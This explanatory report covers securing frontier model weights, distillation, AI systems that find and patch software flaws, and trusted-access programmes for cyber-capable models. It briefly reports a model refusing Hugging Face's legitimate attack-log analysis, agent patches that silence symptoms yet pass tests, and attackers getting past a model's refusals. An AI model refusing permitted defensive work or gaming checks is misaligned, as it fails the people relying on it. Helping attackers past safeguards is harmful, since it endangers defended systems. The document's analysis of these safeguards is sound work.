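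**Encrypting weights while they are in use.** Companies can easily encrypt weights in storage and in transit. But a processor has to decrypt them to run the model, and somebody who controls the machine could then copy them from its memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this with special hardware that decrypts the weights only inside a protected area, and only for approved software, so that even the machine's administrator can't read them.

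RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the right next step, though in mid-2024 the technology was not ready for everyday use. Amazon has since claimed that its servers for AI training have "confidential computing properties" throughout, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of companies' safety frameworks by the research organisation METR. That wording does not make clear whether the weights stay encrypted at every stage of use. The hardware also does not help if the approved software has a flaw that lets an attacker read the weights.

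**Limits on outbound data.** The weights of a frontier model can take up terabytes, so a company can slow their theft by limiting how fast data can leave the place where they are stored.

Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes, which is 16 trillion bits. The time needed to send them out is the size divided by the speed:

- at 100 megabits a second, 16 trillion ÷ 100 million = 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours;
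- at 1 megabit a second, 16 trillion ÷ 1 million = 16 million seconds, or about 185 days.

A thief could copy the model over a weekend at the higher speed, but would need half a year at the lower speed, by which time the model might be out of date. Open-weight models follow the leading closed ones so closely in AISI's tests that a thief willing to wait that long might do nearly as well with a free model released in the meantime.

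These figures are only an illustration, because Anthropic has not published the speed it allows. In 2025 it described its limits as "preliminary". It uses them partly to detect theft, with systems that can block traffic when unusual amounts of data start to leave. It aims to make the limits low enough that a thief would have great difficulty getting the weights out before somebody noticed. Detection is essential because 185 days is not long for most advanced hacking groups, which RAND reports stay inside a network for years before anyone discovers them.

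A limit of one megabit a second would also restrict the answers a company can send to its customers. It allows about 20,000 words a second, which might serve a few hundred customers at once but not millions. The company could instead apply the limit to each machine separately, but an intruder who controlled 100 machines could then send a different part of the weights from each, and the theft would again take 44 hours. This may partly explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about the measure. Some called it incredibly useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought it ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

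The limit does not stop a thief who carries out a disk or finds another copy on a less protected network. A thief can also shrink the weights before copying them out by storing each number less precisely. Halving the size halves the transfer time, usually with some loss of quality. An intruder with enough control over the network might remove the limit, which is why RAND wants hardware to enforce it at SL4.

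**Insider-threat programmes.** An insider-threat programme tries to identify employees who might steal a model, by monitoring how staff use sensitive systems and giving colleagues a way to report concerns. At SL4, RAND adds occasional tests of employees' integrity. The most controversial measures among its experts were those that would seriously harm productivity, collaboration and company culture, and a research company would understandably hesitate to treat its researchers as suspects.

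Anthropic's 2025 policy covered threats from ordinary employees but excluded sophisticated insiders, including those working for a state, though the company said it would keep improving its defences against them. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic plans to keep records of all its critical AI-development work and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by both staff and AI systems.

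### What the companies' frameworks require

METR counted 12 companies with published safety frameworks in December 2025. Every framework covered the security of model weights except the one from Naver, a South Korean company. The table gives Anthropic's latest terms, from July 2026, and the other four companies' terms from December 2025. Companies revise these documents often, so some details may have changed.

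| Company | Standard for model weights | Attacker named | What the company has disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Maintain or improve its existing "ASL-3" protections; SL4 only as a recommendation to the whole industry | Sophisticated non-state attackers | More than 100 controls, a few of them named |
| OpenAI | Six areas of practice for models rated "High", including access management and auditing; extra safeguards during development for "Critical" | None | Some measures, such as encrypted checkpoints for GPT-6 Astra |
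| Google DeepMind | SL2, SL3 or SL4, depending on what the model can do | Those in RAND's scale | Targets, but no level reached |
| Meta | Access for a core research team at "High" risk and for a small number of experts at "Critical" | None | Targets, but no level reached |
| xAI | Standards sufficient to prevent theft, plus measures against distillation | A "motivated non-state actor" | A statement that it already meets this standard |

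Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale most directly, so its targets are the easiest to criticise. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, it recommends SL2 for a model that gives substantial help with severe cyberattacks. A company could meet RAND's definition of SL2 with no defence against its own employees. Google may well do more, but its framework does not require it to. The framework reserves SL3 for models that substantially speed up AI research.

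Meta's wording gives it the most discretion. Even for models with "Critical" risk, it promises protection against hacking only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", so it could decline a measure because of the cost. OpenAI lists sensible kinds of work under six headings but doesn't say which attackers they should stop, so a company could do something under every heading and be at either SL2 or SL4.

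None of the five companies firmly promises, on its own, to withstand the leading state hacking groups, even though the companies know that states are interested in their models. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes model weights and training infrastructure as valuable targets for attackers, "including well-resourced state actors". Anthropic recommends security roughly at SL4 for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons and for models that could automate AI research, but says it cannot commit to following such recommendations unilaterally. Google DeepMind takes a similar position on models that can automate AI research, and says that SL4 "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole".

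Anthropic argues that the total danger depends on every developer. If one company slowed down to protect itself while its rivals did not, the companies with the weakest protection would set the pace of AI development. This argument has some merit, because a state that cannot steal the best model may steal the second best. The careful company would then have paid for security without denying the state very much.

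The argument seems weaker for theft than for other risks, though. A company's weights are worth most to a thief when its model is well ahead of the others, and guarding them then does good whatever its rivals do. Better security is also partly in the company's own interest, since it protects a very expensive asset. A fairer defence of the companies might be that SL4 is slow and costly to reach, and that an honest refusal to promise it is better than a promise they would break. Anthropic does plan to fund ambitious research on security against the world's best-resourced attackers, though this is a much smaller commitment than reaching a level of security. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* records that the company had selected and started two such projects by April 2026.

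### What level have the companies reached?

Nobody outside the companies knows what security level they meet. *Security* estimates their levels but warns that these are "not publicly stated anywhere". The companies' own claims suggest about SL3 at best. xAI says it can stop a motivated non-state thief, and Anthropic aimed its 2025 measures at non-state attackers. Both resemble RAND's description of SL3, but neither company has published a test result showing whether it meets that level.

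An independent assessment of the White House commitments gave the companies an average score of only 17% for the security of their model weights. It scored them on what they had made public, so a company with good security could have scored poorly because it disclosed little.

The Seoul commitments let companies withhold details if publishing them would increase risk, and Anthropic removes some details from its public roadmap partly to avoid helping attackers. But a company with poor security would give the same reason for saying nothing, and outsiders can't tell whether a company is withholding details to prevent attacks or to hide poor security.

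Even a complete list of a company's security measures would not establish that its model weights are safe. If the company requires two people to approve requests, the list would not show whether the second person reads them. Weights can also sit in a cloud provider's data centres, where the provider's staff may have physical access to the machines. Because a thief needs only one route, an inspector who found 37 of RAND's 38 routes closed would still not know that the weights were safe.

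An outside team that knew the company's systems and tried to steal the weights could learn much more. RAND expects such exercises from SL3 upwards, run by an elite external team with substantial funding and access to the system's design and code. A company could publish who ran the exercise, which attacker they imitated and whether they reached the weights, without explaining how. A failed attempt would not prove that every other attacker would fail, but would be better evidence than a list of controls.

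Anthropic's policy allows some outside scrutiny of its security. The company publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, which covers its security measures and how well they work, and marks any redactions. In some cases, an external reviewer must see a nearly complete version and publish an opinion, including on whether the redactions were reasonable. The first report, in February 2026, had a section on notable security controls.

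The review is required only when the report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the removals are serious enough to stop a reader from judging the conclusions. A trust that oversees the company can ask for a review at other times. The reviewers must be experts in testing models for dangerous abilities, but Anthropic does not list computer security among the required skills. Anthropic also commissions a yearly outside review of whether it follows its own policy, but that review covers procedures, not results.

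Other industries have gone further. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) sets out four options for AI, from self-regulation to government inspection.

### Copying a model without stealing its weights

A competitor can also obtain many of a model's abilities through distillation. It sends the model a large number of prompts, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The new model has different weights but some of the same skills. Answers that include the original model's reasoning are especially useful, because the new model can learn the steps as well as the conclusion.

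None of the defences against weight theft was built to stop this. Suppose a developer collects a million answers of about 4 kilobytes each. The total is 4 gigabytes, one five-hundredth of the 2 terabytes in the earlier example, so even at 1 megabit a second the transfer would take only about nine hours. It would also look like normal traffic, since the company routinely sends answers to customers.

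xAI treats the danger as real. In the extract from its framework in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, it says that distilling a model's reasoning has proved "highly effective" at reproducing advanced abilities quickly, with far less computing than the original needed. It says that it has measures against large-scale copying of this kind, but the extract does not describe them. RAND's experts were less certain in 2024. Most agreed that nobody knew how feasible such AI-specific attacks were or would become.

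The available defences against distillation, which is copying a model by training another on its answers, are mostly changes to how a company sells access. The company can limit how many questions each account may ask, a measure RAND lists for SL3, or look for customers who seem to be collecting training data. It can also hide the model's reasoning and show only the answer. However, a determined copier can get around account limits by opening more accounts, and hiding the reasoning makes the product less useful to honest customers, who may want to check it. Distillation therefore limits what a company can gain from perfect weight security as long as it sells the model to the public. Weight security matters more for a model the company keeps to itself.

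The know-how behind a model is even harder to protect than its weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same approach to the techniques that drive AI progress, and identifies 44 ways an attacker could get them. A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its techniques are spread across code, documents, messages and the memories of its staff. An employee could reveal some of them in a short conversation, which limits on outbound data would not catch. A rival with the techniques would still have to pay for the computing to train its own model, so stolen know-how saves it less than stolen weights would. But the know-how may stay useful for longer, because the rival can also apply it to the next model.

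## How does AI find and fix security flaws?

AI companies have also promised to help other people fix their software. The systems they offer for this combine a language model with a lot of ordinary software, which gives the model code to read, runs its tests and filters out some of its mistakes. Both parts matter, but in the largest public competition so far, the winner's lead came more from reliable engineering than from clever use of models.

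### From source code to a tested patch

Designs vary, but most systems go through roughly the same steps. With the invented image library, whose code trusts the size stated at the top of each file, a system might proceed like this:

1. It maps the code, listing the library's functions and working out how data moves between them.
2. It decides what an attacker would want. Photo apps open images from strangers, so the functions that read image files come first, and a script that only the maintainer runs can wait.
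3. It sends out sub-agents, which are separate runs of the model, each with one part of the code to inspect. One of them notices the missing check.
4. It confirms the suspicion by a test, opening a faulty image in an isolated copy of the library to see whether the library fails.
5. It removes duplicates, since two sub-agents may have reported the same mistake.
6. It rates the severity, which depends on what an attacker could gain and how easily.
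7. It writes a report and attaches the faulty image, so that the maintainer can reproduce the failure.
8. It proposes a patch, rebuilds the library, opens the faulty image again and runs the library's own tests to check that ordinary images still open.

In May 2026, Anthropic began offering qualifying customers tools for much of this sequence. One tool maps the code, runs the sub-agents, triages their findings and writes reports. Another builds the threat model, a list of likely targets for the system to examine first.

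Maintainers care most about the test that confirms a flaw. Cloudflare, a company that protects and speeds up websites, found that Mythos Preview would write test code for a suspected flaw, run it in a separate environment and read the results, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, called the AI vulnerability reports of early 2025 "appalling", but he rates Anthropic's recent ones as highly as reports from people, especially when they include a working exploit that an engineer can check immediately.

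Some systems also ask the model to argue against its own finding. Claude Security, Anthropic's scanner for business customers, does this and attaches a confidence score, according to Tech Times' *Anthropic AI Vulnerability Scanner in Enterprise Beta* (2026). This check takes little extra work, but a model that misread the code once may misread it again. Making the program crash is better evidence of a flaw because it doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

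The severity of a flaw is harder to test than whether it is real. Reviewers checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical, and confirmed that 91% were real but only 62% were that serious. Severity depends partly on how people use a program and which users they trust, which the model cannot always determine from the code.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

An AI company can count the flaws its system finds, but it rarely knows how many the system missed. The AI Cyber Challenge avoided this problem because its organisers planted most of the flaws. DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran the contest from 2023 to 2025 with its health counterpart, ARPA-H. Each team had to build a system that could find and patch flaws in real open-source programs without human help.

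Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied the seven finalists' code and the organisers' records. In the August 2025 final, the systems ran for about 143 hours, and each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. The organisers planted 63 flaws, mostly new ones modelled on old bugs, so that a model could not recall the answer from its training data.

Together, the systems found 54 of the 63 flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). No single system matched these totals. DARPA says the systems patched 68% of the flaws they identified, but 43 is 68% of all 63 flaws and about 80% of the 54 they found. At the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%.

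The average patch took 45 minutes. DARPA also gives an average cost of about $152 per task. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, this is the average for all successful submissions, including patches, proofs that a flaw existed, and verdicts on other people's bug reports, so it isn't the cost of repairing a flaw. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws they patched. That figure is too high as an estimate for one team, because several teams often paid to fix the same flaw.

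A fairer estimate comes from the runner-up, the security firm Trail of Bits (2025), which reported spending $181 per point. Its 219.4 points cost about $40,000, or roughly $2,100 for each of the 19 correct packages that linked a proof of a flaw to a working patch. That is low compared with what many security engineers charge, though it excludes the cost of building the system.

| Team | Main approach | Final score | What went wrong |
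|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | Many independent methods at once, including eight patching agents | 392.8 | Failed on every task from one Java program |
| Trail of Bits | Fixed workflows, with models only where older tools fell short | 219.4 | Stalled partway, probably after running out of disk space |
| Theori | Agents with wide freedom to choose their own steps | 210.7 | Probably the same stall; many wrong patches |
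| Fuzzing Brain | 23 simple strategies, in a system written mostly by AI | 153.7 | Many wrong patches |
| Shellphish | 53 components covering a very wide range of techniques | 135.9 | A wrongly set model budget, among other faults |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | Mostly traditional tools, with models in a supporting role | 105.0 | A software bug that cost it most of its patch points |
| Lacrosse | Several models working in parallel | 9.6 | Its central scheduler ran out of memory |

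Most of the gap between the teams came from such breakdowns. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system using only basic techniques would have finished in the top three if it had applied them reliably. The scores are therefore weak evidence of which approach finds flaws best.

Even removing duplicates proved difficult. After its scheduler failed, Lacrosse's only output was more than 1,200 proofs of the same flaw. A maintainer who received those as separate reports would have lost days. Other systems wrongly merged distinct flaws in a program called shadowsocks, which had five planted flaws in one function.

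The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18 in August 2025, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in 10 programs. The systems had patched 12 of those 25 flaws. The finalists had to publish their systems as open-source software, so any maintainer can in principle use them. But the teams built them for large cloud clusters and budgets of hundreds of dollars per task, which many volunteers cannot afford.

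### What a language model adds to older tools

Security teams automated the search for flaws long before language models existed. Fuzzing feeds a program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and records which ones make it crash. Static analysis examines the code without running it, usually by looking for patterns that have caused flaws before. Both are easy to repeat and work well on the kinds of mistakes they are designed to find.

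To see how much language models contributed, Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing alone on the contest's 63 planted flaws, and it found 34. Six of the seven finalists each found 7 to 16 flaws that fuzzing had missed, for a total of 22 different flaws. The researchers attribute most of that gain to language models.

Fuzzing found 30 of the 40 flaws in C programs, but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs. C programs often fail visibly when they mishandle memory. The Java flaws tended to require input in a stricter format, such as a valid spreadsheet or a correctly compressed file, and random changes nearly always produce a file that the program rejects at once. A language model can read the code, work out which format it expects and write a short script that produces valid files. Fuzzers can then start from those files.

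Models were also good at inspecting recent changes. In 15 of the 22 cases that fuzzing missed, the system had information on which lines a developer had just changed. This suggests that a project could use models to check every change before accepting it, instead of searching millions of old lines.

Static analysis, by contrast, can miss flaws that don't match a suspicious pattern. For example, a shop's website might let a customer request a refund without checking that the order belongs to that customer. The code may look normal and will never crash, so a tool has to recognise that only the customer who placed an order should be able to request its refund. Companies claim that models can find such flaws, which is plausible, but the contest mostly rewarded finding flaws that caused a visible failure, so its results are weak evidence of whether they can.

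None of the 2025 systems found certain flaws hidden behind several steps of encryption, because their models' small errors accumulated from one step to the next. The systems also struggled with flaws that made a program run forever instead of crashing, which leave few clues about where the fault lies. Newer models are much more capable and may not have these problems.

False alarms are the greater worry. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* notes that models that detect nearly every real flaw have also reported plausible but imaginary ones in code that was already correct. The Decoder describes a test in which the security company AISLE gave eight models, some of them small, the piece of code containing a flaw that Anthropic had showcased. All eight found the flaw, which shows that Mythos Preview is not the only model able to recognise it. But AISLE chose the code, so the models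 did not have to search for the flaw, and a model that reports flaws in almost any code would also pass.

### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

A system can check automatically that a patch compiles, that the program no longer crashes on the input that triggered the crash, and that the program's own tests still pass. Zhang and colleagues tried two general patching agents on flaws from the contest and had experts read every patch that passed these checks. The experts rejected 38% of the patches from one agent, Claude Code, and 46% from the other.

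Many of the bad patches stopped the symptom without fixing its cause. If a program looped forever, for example, an agent might stop it after a fixed number of iterations. Others blocked one way of triggering the flaw but left another open. Some changed what the program did. In a real image library, a patch stopped the crash but gave pictures the wrong colours along their edges, and none of the library's tests checked for this.

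The better finalists checked each patch more thoroughly, by testing it against several failing inputs, fuzzing the patched program for a few minutes or asking a model to criticise the change. Even so, about 16% and 21% of patches from the two top-scoring systems were wrong. Both general agents ran on a model from February 2025, and current models probably write better patches. But a program's tests still cover only what its developers thought to test, so a maintainer who accepts patches without reading them risks fixing a known flaw while introducing an unknown one.

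### The companies' own systems

Google has separate AI systems for finding and repairing flaws. Google DeepMind and Project Zero built Big Sleep to find them. In November 2024, Google reported that Big Sleep had discovered a memory flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, before the faulty code reached an official release. Existing fuzzing had missed the flaw. In October 2025, Google said that its repair system, CodeMender, had contributed 72 fixes to open-source programs in six months, after researchers had reviewed each one.

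OpenAI announced Aardvark in the same month. It covered the whole sequence, from building a threat model to proposing a patch. OpenAI said Aardvark found 92% of the known and planted flaws in a set of test programs. This figure is not comparable with the 86% in DARPA's contest, because OpenAI ran the test itself on programs it chose. In March 2026, OpenAI turned Aardvark into a product called Codex Security.

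Anthropic has published more figures than the other two, though they also come mostly from the company. Its researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 to find more than 500 flaws in open-source programs by February 2026. Anthropic reports that Claude found the flaw in one of these programs, the PDF processor Ghostscript, after fuzzing and a first analysis of the code had both failed. Claude Security opened to all business customers at the end of April, and within three weeks they had used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own code, which they could do without waiting for a volunteer.

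The company's latest tool removes a safeguard that it had used until then. OSS Scanner, a free service for open-source projects, sends the model's findings to maintainers without any human review, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) explains. Anthropic made the change because human checking had become the bottleneck. Before launch, professional testers checked 97 serious findings from an early version:

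- 85 were good enough to report under Anthropic's disclosure policy;
- 11 were real but repeated a known problem or another finding;
- 1 was wrong.

One false alarm in 97 is an excellent result and partly eases the worry about imaginary flaws. But the sample covers only findings from established projects that the scanner rated high or critical. About one in eight reports would still have taken up a maintainer's time without identifying anything new.

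OSS Scanner also shifts the work of checking findings from Anthropic to the maintainers. They must apply for the service, can pause it, and should join only if they already keep up with verified reports. The usual 90-day deadline doesn't apply to unchecked findings. The service is least suited to the projects that most need help, those with one tired maintainer and a backlog.

### Firefox: a team repairing its own code

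Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found 271 vulnerabilities while testing Mythos Preview and fixed them in Firefox 150. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

Mozilla was unusually well placed to do this because its developers know the code, can judge a report quickly and deliver fixes directly to users through browser updates. Outside projects handle reports far more slowly. As of 2 November, Anthropic (2026) knew of patches for only 629 of the 5,087 flaws it had disclosed to open-source projects. The difference comes more from staff and ownership than from the model, which found many flaws in both cases.

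The number 271 should be interpreted with care. AI Engineer, a developers' conference, cautions in a talk summary that the monthly totals of fixes count bugs, not CVEs, so they shouldn't be compared with CVE figures from other products. Not every browser flaw lets an attacker take over a computer, either. In earlier work with Mozilla, Claude built a few crude exploits for Firefox, but Anthropic says they worked only because the test environment lacked some of the browser's other defences. The tenfold increase also reflects how hard Mozilla looked for flaws, and nobody has published a comparison that gave both models the same time and money.

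Still, 271 repaired flaws are a stronger result than 271 reported ones, at least for users who have installed the update.

### Removing exposed code instead of hunting bugs

Finding flaws one at a time is limited because nobody knows how many remain. The alternative is to reduce the attack surface, the part of a program that an attacker can reach. If a photo app never needs an obsolete image format, its developer can switch off the code that reads it. Attackers then can't reach any flaws in that code, including undiscovered ones.

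On 20 October 2026, Anthropic published a study in which Claude looked for unnecessary exposure in 25 open-source programs with more than 5 million lines of code. Help Net Security's *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning* (2026) reports 493 issues. Most could not harm anyone by themselves, so 493 is not a count of vulnerabilities.

Many of the issues came from settings that interfered with one another. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* reports that Claude listed more than 17,000 settings, 3,842 of which affected security. It found 162 combinations that the programs accepted without a warning or an explanation of their joint effect. In 94 of these, one setting switched off a protection that another was meant to provide. In one server program, a 21-year-old conflict between two settings let visitors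 in without a digital certificate, even though one of the settings required every visitor to present one.

A person could find any one of these by reading the manual and the code closely enough. But 3,842 settings form more than 7 million possible pairs, and even the pairs within single programs are far too many to compare by reading. This seems a good use of a model, because the work is tedious and each answer is easy to check by running the program.

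The study's main example is OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely. Claude found about 4,500 lines of experimental encryption code that strangers could reach before logging in, even on servers whose administrators had excluded that encryption method. They could reach it because OpenSSH examined a visitor's key before checking whether the server allowed that type. Anthropic supplied patches, and version 10.5 made the check happen earlier. Claude then found two remaining gaps, which the maintainers closed in version 10.6. The final changes cut the code that strangers can reach before login by about a fifth in a standard build.

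OpenSSH is among the most closely audited programs in the world, so less careful projects probably have more code to remove. Removing a fifth of the code does not necessarily reduce risk by a fifth, because the removed lines might have held several serious flaws or none. Nobody has measured whether attacks on OpenSSH became less common. Chris Rohlf of Anthropic says the techniques leave unknown flaws in place but "make the vulnerabilities harder to reach".

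Removing exposure can also break things for people who depend on the obsolete image format or the odd combination of settings. For changes to default settings, Anthropic's system therefore runs the same tests on the original and altered programs and requires identical results. If a change would affect people who use other settings, the system leaves the decision to a person. Anthropic is adding the method to OSS Scanner, where it could reduce maintainers' work because a single change can make many future bug reports less urgent.

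### Detecting intrusions and responding to them

Some attacks will succeed however many flaws defenders fix, so organisations also watch their networks for intruders. Most already have software that raises an alert when something looks wrong. A language model can read the alert, collect related records such as recent logins, explain what probably happened and recommend a response.

AI could help most by reducing the number of false alerts. Suppose a network records a million events a day, 10 of which belong to an intruder. A detector that catches all 10 and wrongly flags just 0.1% of the rest will raise about 1,010 alerts, of which 1,000 are false. If a model then dismissed 95% of the false alerts and kept 9 of the 10 real ones, staff would have 59 alerts to read instead of 1,010, but they would miss one real alert, which could be the most important.

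There is little public evidence of how well current models detect attacks. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped one bank detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. The case is encouraging, but it is one success chosen by the company that sells the model. According to TechInformed, Anthropic also says that partners use the model to automate threat detection, and Anthropic's *Defend at the pace threats now demand* says that the company uses Claude across its own detection and investigation work. Neither statement includes a rate of missed intrusions or false alarms.

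AI's record in detecting intrusions is much weaker than its record in finding flaws, partly because detection is harder to test. Researchers can check a suspected flaw by seeing whether it makes the program fail, but a strange login at midnight may come from an intruder or an employee on holiday. Organisations also rarely disclose intrusions, so researchers have few real cases to test models on.

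Mistakes can do more harm when a model responds to attacks automatically. Wrongly reporting a flaw wastes a maintainer's afternoon, but wrongly disconnecting a hospital's server could harm patients. It seems sensible to let models gather evidence freely but require a person's approval for disruptive actions, at least until somebody has measured the models' error rates. Waiting for approval also gives attackers more time, and the fastest attack on AISI's undefended Zero Energy network took little more than five hours. Running the same attacks against a defended network, with and without a model helping its staff, would be a better test of AI detection than anything the companies have published.

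## Who gets access to the most capable cyber models?

A model that can repair a browser can also help someone attack it, so companies that sell such models have to decide who can use their full capabilities. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both chose trusted access, which gives vetted defenders either a model the public cannot use or a version that refuses fewer security tasks.

### Why defenders go first

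The basic argument, made in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), is that other developers will soon release models with similar skills, some of them open-weight. OpenAI cannot prevent that, but it can give defenders its own model first. If the maintainer of the image library finds the missing check in April and users install the patch by June, an attacker who gets an equally good model in September will be too late to use that flaw.

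A company could instead give everyone the same model and block only the harmful requests. But attackers and defenders often make the same requests, so a filter strict enough to stop a criminal will often stop a maintainer too. Hugging Face had this problem in July 2026 while investigating the break-in by OpenAI's agents. A commercial model refused to analyse the attack logs on safety grounds, and Hugging Face did the work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines.

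Under trusted access, companies decide whether to allow a request based partly on who is making it. Neither the request nor an identity check can reveal the user's intentions, but the check makes misuse riskier for the user and gives the company an account it can close.

### OpenAI's programme

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, together with the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals could verify their identity automatically, and teams that wanted a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only group. Members still may not steal data, create malware or run destructive tests. OpenAI also restricts them to systems they own or have permission to test, and standard access does not let them resell the model or build it into products for customers.

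In April OpenAI set out to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also gave a smaller group access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it had trained to refuse fewer security requests. It released Cyber versions of later general models too. In August OpenAI divided access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, named after its wider programme for defenders.

The difference between the tiers depends on how a model refuses. Separate software screens each request and may block it before the model answers. If the request gets through, the model may still decline because of its training. Blue removes the screening for approved defenders, and Red adds a model that OpenAI has trained to decline less often. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version completed advanced requests, such as combining several exploits or bypassing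 a login:

- GPT-5.6 Sol with ordinary safeguards: 1.5%
- GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue: 2.0%
- GPT-5.5-Cyber, the previous specialised model: 57.3%
- GPT-5.6-Cyber through Daybreak Red: 95.0%

Blue is almost useless for this kind of work. The test did not cover everyday tasks such as investigating an incident, where Blue may help much more. The figures come from OpenAI's own set of requests.

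Red customers seem to gain more from looser restrictions than from a more capable model. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol at turning known flaws into exploits, but it scored lower on a test of finding and reporting flaws, apparently because it sometimes wrote shorter reports. On a harder exploit test, Sol did best under the standard limits. An earlier pair of models was also close, with GPT-5.5-Cyber reproducing known flaws in 85.6% of cases and the ordinary GPT-5.5 in 81.8%, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026).

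One of OpenAI's examples shows the effect of that permission. A user asks for a Mac program that avoids the system's password prompts and decrypts the cookies saved by Chrome. Stolen cookies can let someone into an account without its password. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied, and the other three versions refused. A professional tester might need such a program to show a client the danger, but a thief would want it too. In February, OpenAI had given credential theft as an example of a clearly malicious request. Protection in the Red tier therefore has to come mostly from checking who users are and monitoring what they do.

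Companies also have to protect users' accounts, since someone who hijacks one gets the same model. OpenAI required existing individual members to have a physical security key by 1 October 2026. For its later model GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI approves each organisation separately and accepts connections only from approved network addresses.

### The staged release of GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra forced OpenAI to decide how widely to release a model whose hacking ability it considered dangerous. Under its safety framework, a model is "Critical" for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions, which OpenAI published in August:

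- it can find unknown flaws and build working exploits for them, at every level of severity, in many well-protected critical systems without human help; or
- it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

At that point OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra met the standard. On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating. Two days later OpenAI began releasing Astra, which it called the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed.

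The "Critical" rating therefore did not keep the model from the public. OpenAI's framework requires stronger safeguards for such a model during development and before release, and OpenAI judged that it had them. It held back the most advanced cyber features, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get them. Even in November, Blue members had the same safeguards on Astra as everyone else, and only Red members could get a version that refused fewer requests.

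Unlike keeping the whole model private, this restriction leaves anyone with an ordinary account able to try to get past Astra's refusals, as the operators of the 2025 espionage campaign did with Claude. AISI's Zero Energy test, in which the models ran without safeguards, gives some idea of what a successful attempt could make possible. OpenAI is relying on its safeguards to hold against millions of users, whereas Anthropic at first had to trust a few dozen partners not to misuse its model.

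### Anthropic's list of partners and its three tiers

Through Project Glasswing, announced on 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, including Amazon, Microsoft and Apple, but did not sell the model to the public. On 2 June it added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any new member's code could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

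Choosing members this way makes good use of a few places, because each patch can reach many people. But Anthropic also thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, and about 200 members is at most 0.1% of that number. Anthropic said it couldn't widen access further because neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to stop misuse and precise enough not to block defenders.

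Meanwhile, a second scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, let vetted security teams use Anthropic's less capable models with fewer restrictions. On 6 October Anthropic merged the two schemes into one with three tiers, all of which give access to its Mythos models. The table compares these tiers with OpenAI's.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it is meant for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Organisations and individuals | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws |
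| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Authorised break-in tests, building exploits |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids, aircraft and bank transfers |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Finding flaws, reviewing code, responding to incidents, checking patches |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Individuals and organisations | Advanced research on flaws, confirming exploits, security tests |

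Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the conditions for access in unusual detail. An independent researcher applying for the Defense tier must show a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation applying for the Red Team tier must confirm that it uses background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outbound network traffic, and must prove its experience, for example with staff certificates or a recent credit for finding a CVE. Anthropic aims to answer Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team reviews.

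Some uses are forbidden in every tier, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. A security firm also needs separate approval before it uses the models for clients. In a managed service, for example, clients may receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed, so that unvetted customers cannot use the models through the firm.

Members must normally let Anthropic keep their data so that it can look for misuse. This creates a risk for defenders. A bank that uses Claude to search its own code gives Anthropic a record of flaws the bank hasn't yet fixed, which would be valuable to a thief. Anthropic exempts some organisations and plans to let others keep the data in cloud storage they control.

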